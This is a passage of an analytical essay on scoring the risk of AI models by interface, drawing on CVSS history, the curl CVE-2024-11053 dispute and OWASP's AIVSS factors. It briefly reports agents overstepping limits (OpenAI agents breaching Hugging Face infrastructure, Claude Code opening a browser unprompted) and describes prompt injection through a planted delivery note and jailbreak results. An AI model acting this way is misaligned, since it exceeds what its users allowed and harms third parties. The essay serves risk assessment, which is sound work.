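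Customers make the final adjustment, using the environmental factors to turn the vendor's score into a score for a particular deployment. In one example from FIRST's guide, a firewall lowers the score of a flaw in a network device from 9.3 to 8.7. The guide also compares a device in a high-security government room with an identical one providing public wifi at a music festival.

The parallel is weakest when someone has to re-score the product. Re-scoring a library flaw for a new program is mostly a matter of inspection, because a programmer can read the program's code and establish that it never calls the faulty function. A model in a new interface has to be tested again, because its refusal rates change when tools are merely visible, and reading the product's code can't establish that the model will refuse a harmful request.

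### The curl case

The guidance on libraries has not prevented serious disagreements. curl is a free tool and library for transferring data over the Internet, with more than twenty billion installations. On 11 December, its maintainers published *CVE-2024-11053* (2024), an advisory about a password leak. If one server redirected curl to another, curl could send the first server's password to the second. This happened only if the user's .netrc file, which stores logins for different servers, had an entry that matched the second server but lacked a password. The project rated the flaw Low.

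The curl project does not publish CVSS scores. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was filling in missing scores at the time and rated the flaw CVE-2024-11053 at 9.1, which is Critical. Security websites began to report a critical flaw in curl, the first since 2013. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2024), wrote in *The CVE-2024-11053 Sunday shenanigans* that he sent CISA a correction on Sunday 15 December, suggesting 5.3. Within hours, CISA published 3.4 instead.

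One flaw had therefore received three scores in less than a week, in the Critical, Medium and Low bands. OSV's *CVE-2024-11053* (2024) records the vector for the final score, which describes a complex attack that requires a user's participation and reveals only limited information. But an advisory record reproduced by CIRCL (2024), last modified in November 2025, still marked the flaw as Critical.

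Stenberg's *CVSS is dead to us* (2025) explains why the curl project stopped using CVSS. He thinks it might work for someone who knows exactly how a product is used and what an exploit would do to it, but the maintainers of a general-purpose library don't know that. They may have good reason to think a flaw affects few users or only an unusual platform, but the CVSS calculator can't take this into account, and it tends to give network software high scores. He made a similar complaint in *NVD makes up vulnerability severity levels* (2023). The curl team now discusses each flaw and assigns it one of four severity levels. It has considered publishing placeholder scores to keep CISA from adding its own, but a score needs a full vector, and Stenberg regards inventing one as close to lying.

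Some replies to his post blamed CISA, and they were partly right. The same calculator that produced 9.1 also produced 3.4, so CVSS could give a score that matched the project's view once someone chose suitable levels. Pete Allor of Red Hat defended CVSS on similar grounds in CyberScoop. He said the analysts at the National Vulnerability Database knew too little about the flaws and scored "everything globally at its worst case" to be safe.

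Other defenders repeat FIRST's advice to adjust the base score for local conditions, but that depends on users making the adjustment. Stenberg describes scanners that raise an alarm for any product with a score above a threshold, and contracts that require a fix within a set number of days. Adjusting the score doesn't help users whose scanners or customers don't take the adjustment into account.

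A member of FIRST's CVSS group replied that it was hard to find one assessment that works for every platform, and that the group was discussing guidance on scoring each platform separately. Stenberg doubted that anyone could fix the problem, because no single score will suit every environment. He would have each user or distributor set scores for their own uses. Both sides largely accept that one score is hard to fit to every platform, but they disagree about whether an imperfect common score is better than none. Sasha Romanosky, who helped create CVSS, told CyberScoop that he had yet to see anyone come up with something better.

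A provider that publishes one score for a model would be in the position that Stenberg objects to. Unlike the curl project, however, it runs most of its interfaces on its own servers and knows what tools and safeguards each includes. A developer of open-weight models knows as little about how people use the weights they've downloaded as curl's maintainers know about how people use curl.

### Whether an API contains the agent

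The strongest case against separate ratings starts from what a customer can build. It has five premises:

1. An API gives customers the same weights as the provider's own agent.
2. Customers can connect tools to those weights and run them in a loop, using ordinary software.
3. The agent they build can do about as much harm as the provider's.
4. The API's safeguards do not prevent this.
5. A rating should cover whatever customers can readily build.

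If all five conditions hold, the API's risk rating should be at least as high as the agent's. A lower rating would be misleading, because anyone refused access to the agent could buy API access and build a replacement.

Providers do not give every customer the same access. For example, Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted organisations, according to Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell. Vetting reduces the number of people who could build a dangerous agent, but it does not limit what approved customers can do. It supports a lower rating for the API only if the provider vets API customers more strictly than users of its agent.

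A competent programmer can write a basic version of the loop in an afternoon, and a model can write it for someone who can't. The program sends a request to the model, runs whatever command comes back, adds the output to the next request and repeats. Some providers offer hosted tools, such as a search engine or a code sandbox, that run on their own servers. Leaving these out of an API does little to limit what customers can do, because they can run similar tools themselves. Their versions may even be more dangerous, since the provider's sandbox has restrictions that a customer's own computer lacks. A hosted tool makes a lasting difference only when it gives access to something the customer couldn't otherwise reach, such as a private database.

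But a basic loop may not match the provider's agent. In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports a prediction by the policy researcher Miles Brundage that gaps between AI systems will come less from the models' core capability than from safety restrictions, the computing power spent on each task and scaffolding, which is the software around a model. If so, skill still matters for the hardest tasks. Cost matters less than skill. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the longest attempts on UK AISI's simulated network, at 100 million tokens, would cost $500 each, which is enough to deter a casual attacker but not a criminal group. The provider's own agent would also need those tokens, so the price adds little to the difference in risk between the two interfaces.

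Filters are the best answer to the argument, because a provider can apply them to API traffic too. Anthropic says its cybersecurity filters accompany the model rather than a single product. It intends the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block requests for ransomware, among other things, so a customer who builds a ransomware agent on the API would still have to get past them. How well filters work varies greatly between providers. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the same attacks produced hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest of four frontier models and none against the two strongest.

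Even a good filter can check only what passes through it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property* that a phishing email is itself an ordinary email. The malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which never reaches the model. A filter that blocked all such emails would also block marketing. They think reviewing the hundreds of requests an account may have made is much easier than judging each one as it arrives. A provider can review API customers' requests this way, but some of the harm may already have happened by then.

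The first four premises therefore hold fairly well for a customer with bad intentions, some programming skill and a few hundred dollars, unless the provider has unusually strong filters or account checks. CVSS practice supports the fifth for the same customer. FIRST's guides compare two flaws that reveal an administrator's password. In the first, an attacker on the Internet obtains the password, but the scorer doesn't know whether the attacker can use it anywhere, so the scorer counts only the loss of secrecy and the flaw scores 7.5 in version 3.1. In the second, the attacker already has an account on the machine and can log in again as the administrator, so the scorer counts full control and the flaw scores 7.8. Scorers should follow the consequences as far as they are confident the attacker can go, and an API customer certainly has a computer on which to run a loop.

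The argument also applies to chat, which weakens it. A person can copy commands from a chat window, run them and paste the results back, or write software that does the typing. This is slower and easier for the provider to notice. If every possible extension counted, all four interfaces would get the same rating by definition, so an assessor has to state how much effort, money and skill the rating assumes.

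### Interfaces as offered and as extended

An assessor can rate the interface as offered, which is what the provider ships, or the interface as extended, which is what a user can build on it with ordinary software. The choice should depend on the kind of harm.

For deliberate misuse, the extended interface is the right one to score. A dismissed employee who wants to wipe the shop's customer table will choose whichever set-up works best, and will add a loop if the API comes without one. A low rating for the bare API would therefore understate the risk from the people it was meant to cover.

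Accidents happen to people using a product in the ordinary way, and the shop owner who asks for advice in a chat window won't accidentally build an agent. Rating chat as if it could delete records would overstate the danger of an accident and give the owner no reason to choose chat over the agent. Developers who build an agent on the API will have accidents with it, but FIRST's rule for libraries handles these sensibly by requiring whoever builds a product on the shared component to score that product.

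An outsider who plants an instruction in a delivery note can't add tools either. The attack can use only the functions and logins that the shop has already connected, so the interface as offered is again the better unit to score. The provider of a bare API can therefore say little about this risk, because it depends on whether the customer's program reads text from strangers and what it does with the model's reply.

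The API would then have a high rating for misuse and a low or conditional one for accidents and manipulation. Averaging the two would misstate both. When an attacker can combine two software flaws, FIRST, which maintains CVSS, lets scorers take the easier way in from one and the worse damage from the other, provided that they publish the separate scores beside the combined one. A provider could similarly publish one rating for the API alone and another for the API with a customer's loop and tools.

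With autonomous code execution, the difference between the two versions nearly disappears, because the agent can extend the interface itself. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Code to find out why a web page had an unwanted scroll bar, then stepped away. When he returned, he saw his computer open a window in his regular Firefox browser and go to the relevant part of the page. He had not told the agent to use any browser automation. No harm resulted, but an assessor working from a list of the product's official tools would have left out the browser. For this interface, "as offered" has to include everything the agent's account on the machine can reach.

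### The model or the system

The choice of unit reflects a broader dispute about whether safety is a property of the model at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. Besides phishing, they give the example of a propagandist who has a model summarise true news stories and then adds misleading context, which would work even if the model refused to write anything false. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, in places such as email scanners.

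Their essay is mostly about misuse. They allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. For agents, the argument seems to apply at least as strongly to accidents as to misuse. Whether the shop survives a mistaken deletion depends on whether it has a backup, which no one can learn by testing the weights.

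One of their examples is outdated. They wrote in March 2024 that information on making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could give meaningful help with biological weapons. Any interface can deliver much of that help, so a rating of the model, adjusted for filters and account checks, would cover most of what an assessor needs to know about this hazard.

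In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to put a safeguard in the model and sometimes in the system or the deployment, and he objected to blanket statements that exclude either option. His position conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's less than the titles suggest. O'Keefe is concerned with where to intervene, and training a model to refuse can reduce harm in thousands of products at once. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what information a safety judgement requires. Someone who accepts O'Keefe's point could still need to know how a model is deployed before rating its risk.

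Safety engineers make a similar distinction. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "downstream" for the traditional practice of assessing a system where people will use it, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They use "upstream" for work on frontier models that isn't tied to a particular application, such as studying whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies an established definition of a safety-critical system, one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property, and finds that frontier AI meets it in some deployment contexts. The same weights could therefore be safety-critical in a hospital but not in a shop.

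An interface sits between upstream and downstream components, and several parties may control parts of it. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a response to the crisis. The company ends up with a formal report on someone who was having a bad day. A test of the language model alone would miss this, because the problem began before the model received any input. Neumann and Singh want audits of whole systems to complement tests of models. They also warn that each party can generally see only the components it manages. This limits what a provider's interface rating can cover, so the rating would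 have to list the components it assumes and leave the rest to the customer.

### What developers rate now

Anthropic already uses all four units, though it doesn't combine them into a rating for each interface. Its judgement about biological and chemical weapons concerns what the model can do, so it would be the same if the company sold only a chat product. Its refusal tests compare claude.ai with the API, and its prompt injection tests separate coding, computer use and browsing. The jailbreak scale rates findings, and the monitoring of how Anthropic's own staff use Mythos 5.1 covers something close to a deployment.

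The boundaries between these units are not always clear. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports results for attacks on agents and applies them "by extension" to Fable 5. This is reasonable if the results measure a property of the weights, but less reasonable if they measure a property of the whole product, because products with the same weights can have different filters.

Anthropic chose to fix weaknesses in Mythos 5 through the claude.ai system prompt, so a single rating for the model could have been wrong for one of the interfaces. A rating based on tests from before the fix would have overstated the risk on claude.ai, while one based on later tests of claude.ai would have understated the risk through the API.

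## Choosing the factors and their levels

Scoring an interface starts with a list of factors, each with a few fixed levels. A factor helps compare chat, API, tool use and autonomous code execution only if it varies between them. Scorers have to be able to observe it, and two people who read the level definitions should pick the same level. No two factors should count the same thing.

"Must the owner approve each deletion before it runs?" would be a good factor for the online shop. "Does the product use a large language model?" would be useless because the answer is yes for all four interfaces. The answer to "How trustworthy is the model?" may vary, but nobody can look it up, and two assessors would probably interpret the question differently.

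### What CVSS added and dropped

Version 1 of CVSS went into use without wide outside review. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) describes how several organisations then scored the same flaws and looked for the causes of their disagreements.

One cause was impact bias, a base factor for whether confidentiality, integrity or availability mattered most in a piece of software. Version 1 suggested a bias towards confidentiality for encryption software, but some users care more that their messages arrive unaltered. Analysts found the factor hard to determine for most software and assigned it inconsistently. Version 2 moved it to the environmental group, so that users, who know what matters most to them, can set it. The shop's backup is also specific to the user's environment.

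Analysts also disagreed about whether a web server ran with administrator rights or ordinary user rights. Under version 2, they were to assume whichever was more common. Analysts often couldn't tell how much access a flaw gave, so the group also decided that full and partial control should score no more than two points apart, which limited the error from a wrong guess.

Version 1 also counted the difficulty of writing attack code twice. Access complexity partly measured that difficulty, and a later adjustment lowered the score if no working code existed. Once a worm is spreading, the difficulty of writing it makes no difference to the computers it infects. But the adjustment could only lower a score, so it could not cancel the 20% discount for complexity, and a flaw exploited by a hard-to-write worm scored lower than one exploited by a worm that was easy to write. Version 2 limited access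 complexity to the difficulty of carrying out the attack once the code exists.

The same factor shows how hard it is to define levels. In version 1, "High" complexity could mean a short time window, an unusual configuration or a victim who had to open an email. Version 2 added a Medium level. Version 3 went back to two levels and made the victim's part a separate factor, user interaction. It also replaced the number of times the attacker had to log in, which version 2 counted, with the level of privileges the attacker needed.

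Version 4.0 split complexity again because, FIRST said, "High" lowered the score equally for two very different obstacles. Bypassing a defence such as the random arrangement of a program's memory takes engineering, while winning a race between two processes may only take repeated attempts. Defences now count under attack complexity and races under attack requirements. A single AI factor called "safeguards" would have the same fault as the old metric, because it would put a content filter, a sandbox and an approval step on one scale.

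Version 4.0 also dropped the adjustments for whether a fix existed and how well confirmed the report was. FIRST's list of changes gives no reason, but it lists an official fix and a confirmed report as the usual levels. A factor that nearly always has the same level does little to distinguish one flaw from another.

### Scope and its replacement

Scope was an attempt to count harm outside the flawed product. The problem arose in 2006 with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a website that then runs in visitors' browsers. Some analysts scored the effect on the website and others the effect on visitors, which Reid and colleagues describe as a large source of discrepancies. Version 2 counted only the effect on the website, usually a partial loss of integrity. This gave scorers a clear rule but left the harm to visitors out of the score.

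Version 3.0 brought that harm back in 2015 with Scope, a base factor with two levels. "Unchanged" meant that the damage was limited to resources under the same security authority as the flawed component. "Changed" meant that it spread to something else, such as a visitor's browser or, for a flaw in a virtual machine, the computer hosting it. A changed Scope generally raised the score. However, the vector still had only one set of levels for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so someone who saw "changed" and three High impacts couldn't tell which system they affected.

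Version 3.1, released in 2019, kept the factor but reworded its explanation. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* also describes a fault in the version 3.0 formula that occurred only when Scope was set to Changed. In one example, raising the confidentiality loss from Low to High lowered the environmental score from 5.6 to 5.5.

CVSS version 4.0 removed the Scope factor. According to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming*, people who used Scope regularly found it confusing and hard to measure. Vendors had also scored it inconsistently, according to an article on Vulners, a vulnerability database. Scorers now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent systems. Under the official specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, subsequent systems can include human safety.

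The new factors record where the damage falls, but scorers still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. If an attacker tricks a website into running database commands, FIRST usually treats the database as part of the vulnerable system because it assumes that both use the same credentials. A flaw that lets an attacker fill up a shared disk also has no subsequent impact, because the application could already write to the disk. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a member of the XWiki software project was still unsure how to score cross-site scripting, the case that had divided analysts in 2006. Browsers already isolate websites from each other, so it was unclear how the attack harmed the browser itself.

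The split suits a model with tools because the damage often falls on something other than the model. If a delivery note tricks the shop's assistant into emailing the customer list to a stranger, the assistant itself still works. When OpenAI's agents breached parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, the harm was to another company. Version 3 would have recorded a changed Scope and one set of impacts in these cases, whereas version 4.0 can record no damage to the agent's own system and serious damage elsewhere.

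A rubric for AI would need to state that harm to systems reached through permitted tools counts as subsequent impact, because one of FIRST's examples could be read to exclude it. In that example, an application already gives users limited access to a shared resource, such as system files, and a flaw lets an attacker reach more of it. FIRST counts no subsequent impact because a valid path across the boundary already existed. Every tool that a developer connects to a model is a valid path in this sense. Read literally, the example would mean that an assistant tricked into misusing the shop's email account has no subsequent impact.

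### Factors that hardly vary

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether existing factors could distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to copy a model and poisoned training data. They scored each attack with CVSS and three other systems. DREAD rates a threat on five scales, such as damage and affected users. OWASP Risk Rating combines scales for likelihood and impact. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) produces a decision about how urgently to act rather than a numerical score.

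Three AI systems of the time, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI, chose the levels. Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged their answers for each factor and reviewed the reasoning. For the numerical systems, they measured variation by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, whose levels are categories, they used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of attacks at level i. If all 56 attacks have the attack vector "network", H is 0. If half are "network" and half are "local", H is 1 bit. If 55 are "network" and one is "local", H is 0.13 bits.

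Scores varied little from one attack to another, and the more general factors separated the attacks better than specific ones like those in CVSS. A factor with an entropy of 0 doesn't help rank attacks because it has the same value for every attack, as when all of them are network attacks.

The study is weak evidence against CVSS as it stands now. Averaging three answers pulls scores towards the middle, and the study had no independent measure of how much the attacks differed, so some of the low variation may have been accurate. Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method on nine known software flaws. The CVSS vectors matched the official ones for seven, but all four SSVC values matched for only one. The flaws were years old, so the models may have reproduced published scores from their training data.

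The 56 attacks also provide little evidence about interfaces. Attack vector could be "network" for nearly every attack on a hosted model and still distinguish that model from one running on a laptop. Someone rating interfaces has to check that each factor varies across them.

### The ten AIVSS factors

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, has since designed factors specifically for agents. Huang (2026) announced the current version of OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from a finding's CVSS base score and raises it according to ten factors. It treats a database flaw as worse in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. Since the factors describe the agent and not the flaw, an assessor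 can also use them to describe an interface.

Each factor has a level of 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in a sandbox or on non-critical tasks | Acts alone on production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Some can write, within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority, such as control of cloud servers |
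| Language | Structured input only | Plain language for questions and searches, not for actions | Plain language directly drives plans and tool calls |
| Context | Takes no account of its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive autonomous decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Limited variation and strict guardrails | High variation and weak guardrails |
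| Opacity | Full record of what it did and why | Partial logs, "black box" reasoning | No way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, such as one login per tool | Takes on new roles while running |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
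| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The next table applies these levels to typical interfaces as offered. The tool-using assistant has a short list of functions and needs approval for consequential calls. The agent works unattended on live systems.

| Factor | Chat | Bare API | Tool use | Autonomous code execution |
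|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0: the user runs any command | 0: the model only returns text | 0.5: looks things up alone, but needs approval to delete | 1: nobody reviews actions first |
| Tools | 0: none | 0: none | 0.5: a few functions, some of which can write | 1: anything its account can access |
| Language | 0.5: answers questions | 0.5: answers requests | 1: a request leads to tool calls | 1: one instruction leads to hours of actions |
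| Context | 0: sees only the conversation | 0: sees only the request | 0.5: sees the results of its calls | 1: acts on files, web pages and error messages |
| Non-determinism | 0.5: the provider's instructions and filters limit replies | 1: the developer may add no guardrails | 0.5: fixed functions limit what can vary | 1: writes different code on each run |
| Opacity | 0.5: logs show messages, not reasons | 0.5: logs show requests, not reasons | 0.5: logs show calls, not reasons | 0.5: logs show commands, not reasons |
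| Persistence | 0.5: remembers the conversation | 0: each request stands alone | 0.5: remembers the session | 1: leaves files for later runs |
| Identity | 0: has no accounts to use | 0: has no accounts to use | 0.5: a separate login for each tool | 0.5: one account, plus logins stored on the machine |
| Multi-agent | 0: works alone | 0: works alone | 0: works alone | 0.5: may start a helper agent |
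| Self-modification | 0: fixed by the provider | 0: fixed by the developer | 0: fixed by the developer | 1: writes and runs code |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

Other levels are defensible. A chat product that remembers earlier conversations would get 1 for persistence and a total of 2.5. If the API were scored with a customer's own loop and tools, it would get most of the agent's levels and a total of around 8.5 instead of 2.0.

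The order of the totals is plausible, but the tie between chat and the API is misleading. The API scores half a point more for non-determinism because it may lack the chat product's standing instructions and filters, and half a point less for persistence because it keeps no memory between requests. The two adjustments cancel out, even though a lack of memory does nothing to prevent a harmful reply to the next request.

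Opacity is 0.5 for all four interfaces, so it doesn't help an assessor judge which is riskier. It could equally have been 1 throughout, because a language model's reasons are largely hidden in any interface, which fits both the "black box" reasoning of the middle level and the untraceable actions of the top one. OWASP gave opacity, autonomy, language and context a 1 in each of the first five of its ten worked examples. These four factors together contributed 4 points every time, so they didn't distinguish those five examples from one another, partly because all the examples are about agents.

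Some of the other levels are hard to interpret consistently. Under the rubric, an agent that can generate or run code scores 1 for self-modification. In OWASP's first example, an attacker gets an agent to run malicious code through internal development tools, but the agent scores 0.5 because it does not modify itself with arbitrary code. Two careful scorers could easily disagree about whether the factor covers all code or only code that changes the agent.

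The non-determinism factor combines how much behavior varies with how strong the guardrails are. An agent that deleted the wrong customers every time would be deterministic and could score 0. An assistant that can only read also scores 0 on the tools factor, although reading a stranger's delivery note is enough to expose it to prompt injection.

### Double counting

In the table, autonomy, tools and context have the same levels (0, 0, 0.5 and 1). Factors can rise together without measuring the same thing. An assistant that had an administrator's login but needed approval for every step would get 0 for autonomy and 1 for tools. An assessor who finds such cases has a reason to keep both factors.

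Some of the rubric's factors overlap by definition. An agent scores 1 for autonomy only if it acts alone on production or critical systems, which depends on what its tools can reach. The language factor is 1 only if prompts drive tool calls, and the context factor is 1 only if signals drive autonomous decisions. Giving a model one powerful tool can therefore raise several factors.

OWASP tells scorers to rate CVSS subsequent-system impact by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated permissions and links to other agents. This fills the gap left by FIRST's example about valid paths, but AIVSS then counts the same access twice. In OWASP's first example, subsequent impacts are High because the agent is connected to internal development tools. The agent then gets one point for its tools and another for its links to other agents in the development pipeline.

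An approval step can also count twice. It lowers autonomy and may lower the CVSS base score, because an attack that succeeds only if the owner clicks "approve" requires active user interaction.

CVSS dealt with its overlap in version 2 by narrowing a definition, and the same approach could work here. Autonomy could cover only whether a person approves actions before they take effect, with separate levels for approving all actions, only consequential ones, or none. The agent's reach would then count only once. For a specific finding, it could count under the subsequent-system impact. A rating of a whole interface has no CVSS base score to start from, so reach would count under the tools factor.

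### What the ten factors leave out

The ten factors describe the software and permissions around a model, not the model's capability or propensity. Two models with very different refusal rates, like some that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, would get the same ten levels if they ran the same assistant. An assessor would therefore have to supplement the total with test results for the model itself.

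CVSS 4.0 also lacks a scored factor for reversibility. Its optional Recovery factor has levels for automatic recovery, recovery by the user and no recovery, but it covers restoring a service, not lost data, and FIRST excludes it from the score. An interface rating could instead record whether the product saves a restore point before it acts.

Another optional CVSS factor, Automatable, records whether an attacker could automate every step of an attack. A similar factor would help break the tie between chat and the API, since an API customer can easily write a program that sends thousands of harmful requests.

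AIVSS doesn't count users either. Version 2 of CVSS had an environmental factor for the share of systems that were vulnerable, with levels for up to 25%, 26% to 75%, and above 75%, but version 3 removed it. A provider knows roughly how many people use each of its interfaces and could report the number in broad bands. The number matters most for accidents, since misuse may depend more on a small group of determined attackers than on millions of ordinary users.

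The identity factor covers only the accounts an agent uses. A separate factor for checks on users' identities could have levels for anonymous users, verified accounts and vetted organisations. It should affect only the misuse rating, because a shop owner who has passed an identity check can still approve the wrong deletion.

The provider's ability to withdraw access is harder to place. It would hardly vary between the four hosted interfaces, because a provider can suspend an account on any of them. Autonomous code execution is a partial exception, since suspending the account stops the model's next step but may not stop a script that the agent has already started. The factor would still be essential for comparing a hosted model with an open-weight one, because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

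FIRST allows such factors to be added to CVSS only as new groups, with their own vector beside the standard one. With ND and PS as invented abbreviations for non-determinism and persistence, the chat vector might include `EXT:1.0/ND:0.5/PS:0.5` and the API vector `EXT:1.0/ND:1.0/PS:0.0`. A reader could then see that the two interfaces differ, even though both total 2.0.

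## Turning the factor levels into a score

Adding up the ten factor levels gives AIVSS totals of 2.0 each for chat and the bare API, 4.5 for tool use and 8.5 for autonomous code execution. OWASP's equation then combines each total with a CVSS score. Both steps treat the numbers as amounts, although the scorer has observed only that one level is higher than another.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

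An ordinal scale only puts things in order. The CVSS bands are ordinal. Critical is worse than High, and High is worse than Medium, but nobody has defined how much worse. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. The difference between 10°C and 20°C is the same as between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, which makes multiplication meaningful. A loss of $200 is twice as large as a loss of $100, and together they make a loss of $300.

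The levels of an AIVSS factor are ordinal. A product that remembers only the current session has more persistence than one with no memory and less than one that remembers earlier sessions, but the definitions don't place it exactly halfway between them. The next table varies the number for the middle level and keeps the lowest at 0 and the highest at 1.

| Middle level counts as | Chat | Bare API | Tool use | Autonomous code execution |
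|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 9.4 |

Chat and the API tie only if the middle level is worth exactly 0.5. At 0.2 the API scores as riskier, and at 0.8 chat does. Multiplying the numbers would change the result even more, because chat, the API and tool use each have at least one factor at 0 and would all score 0.

Adding or multiplying ranked labels needs a justification from outside the labels. This could be loss data showing that a step up on one factor adds about as much harm as a step up on another, or a set of expert comparisons that the resulting scores reproduce. It could also be a theory about quantities measured on ratio scales, such as expected loss, which is probability multiplied by the size of the loss.

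### The formula in CVSS 3.1

CVSS has faced this problem since its first version. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* gives each level a number and puts the numbers into a formula. If the damage stays within one security authority (Scope is "unchanged"), the formula is:

Loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × Loss

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

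Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. The levels have these values:

| Factor | Value of each level |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
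| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

If Scope is "changed", two of the privilege values rise, to 0.68 for Low and 0.5 for High. The formula then multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08 before applying the cap, and it calculates impact differently:

Impact = 7.52 × (Loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Loss − 0.02)¹⁵

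In the simpler version, Wixey's example of a High flaw, which exposes confidential data to anyone on the Internet, has an impact of 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to a score of 7.5. If the attacker could also alter all the data, impact would rise by 1.6 points. If the attacker could shut the system down as well, impact would rise by another 0.7 and the score would be 9.8.

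The numeric values assigned to the levels determine the size of each step, which the labels alone don't specify. For an attack that is otherwise as easy as possible, moving from local to adjacent access adds 0.3 points, while moving from adjacent to network access adds 1.1.

FIRST's committee derived the values from its members' opinions of severity. It described a set of real flaws as vectors, and its members sorted them into five severity levels, each with a target range of scores. FIRST then had the consultancy Deloitte & Touche adjust the formula until the scores fell in the right ranges. No version met every target, so the committee accepted misses of up to 0.5 points. It then checked some of the rest of the 2,592 possible vectors. FIRST has not published enough of the underlying data for others to repeat the exercise.

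### The objection to the formula and a test of it

Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute criticized the formula in a December 2018 paper. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reported that the group thought CVSS might be doing more harm than good, partly because so many organisations treat the base score as a measure of risk. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues returned to the subject in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021).

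Critics object that the CVSS v3 formula turns ordered categories into quantities without empirical or theoretical grounds, which they compare to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6". Giving every level a number also makes unrelated factors interchangeable, so that some amount of lost confidentiality equals some amount of attack complexity. FIRST's specification gives no reason for valuing an "adjacent" attack vector at 0.62 or for raising one term to the fifteenth power.

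Spring then helped to test the formula. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) agree that arithmetic of this kind is usually invalid. They argue that it is still acceptable to use the formula as a black box if people use the scores only to rank flaws and someone has checked that the ranking is right.

To check it, they took the 66 vectors that cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. Twelve members of the CVSS committee compared the vectors in pairs, rating one as much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe than the other. This took them an average of three and a half hours. One expert had entered every judgement backwards, which was discovered because the results contradicted everyone else's. The researchers then combined the 12 sets of judgements by vote into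 a single ranking with 16 steps.

CVSS 3.1 scores differed from the nearest set of scores that fit this ranking by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 vectors fell in the wrong severity band: it scored 6.8 (Medium), but a score that fit the ranking would be about 7.2 (High).

This is good evidence that the formula reproduces the opinions of the people who maintain it, at least for common flaws. It is weaker evidence for the specific scores, since many different sets of scores would fit the same ranking. It also doesn't fully answer the objection, because it doesn't show that a one-point difference represents the same difference in severity everywhere on the scale, or that the experts were right.

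### Version 4.0's lookup table

FIRST abandoned the formula in CVSS version 4.0 and started from expert rankings instead. Vectors with similar severity are grouped into a MacroVector, and a lookup table gives the score for the worst case in each group. For a less severe flaw, the calculator subtracts a little from that score by interpolation, based on how far the flaw's levels are from those of the worst case. OWASP summarises this method in its guide to AIVSS version 0.5.

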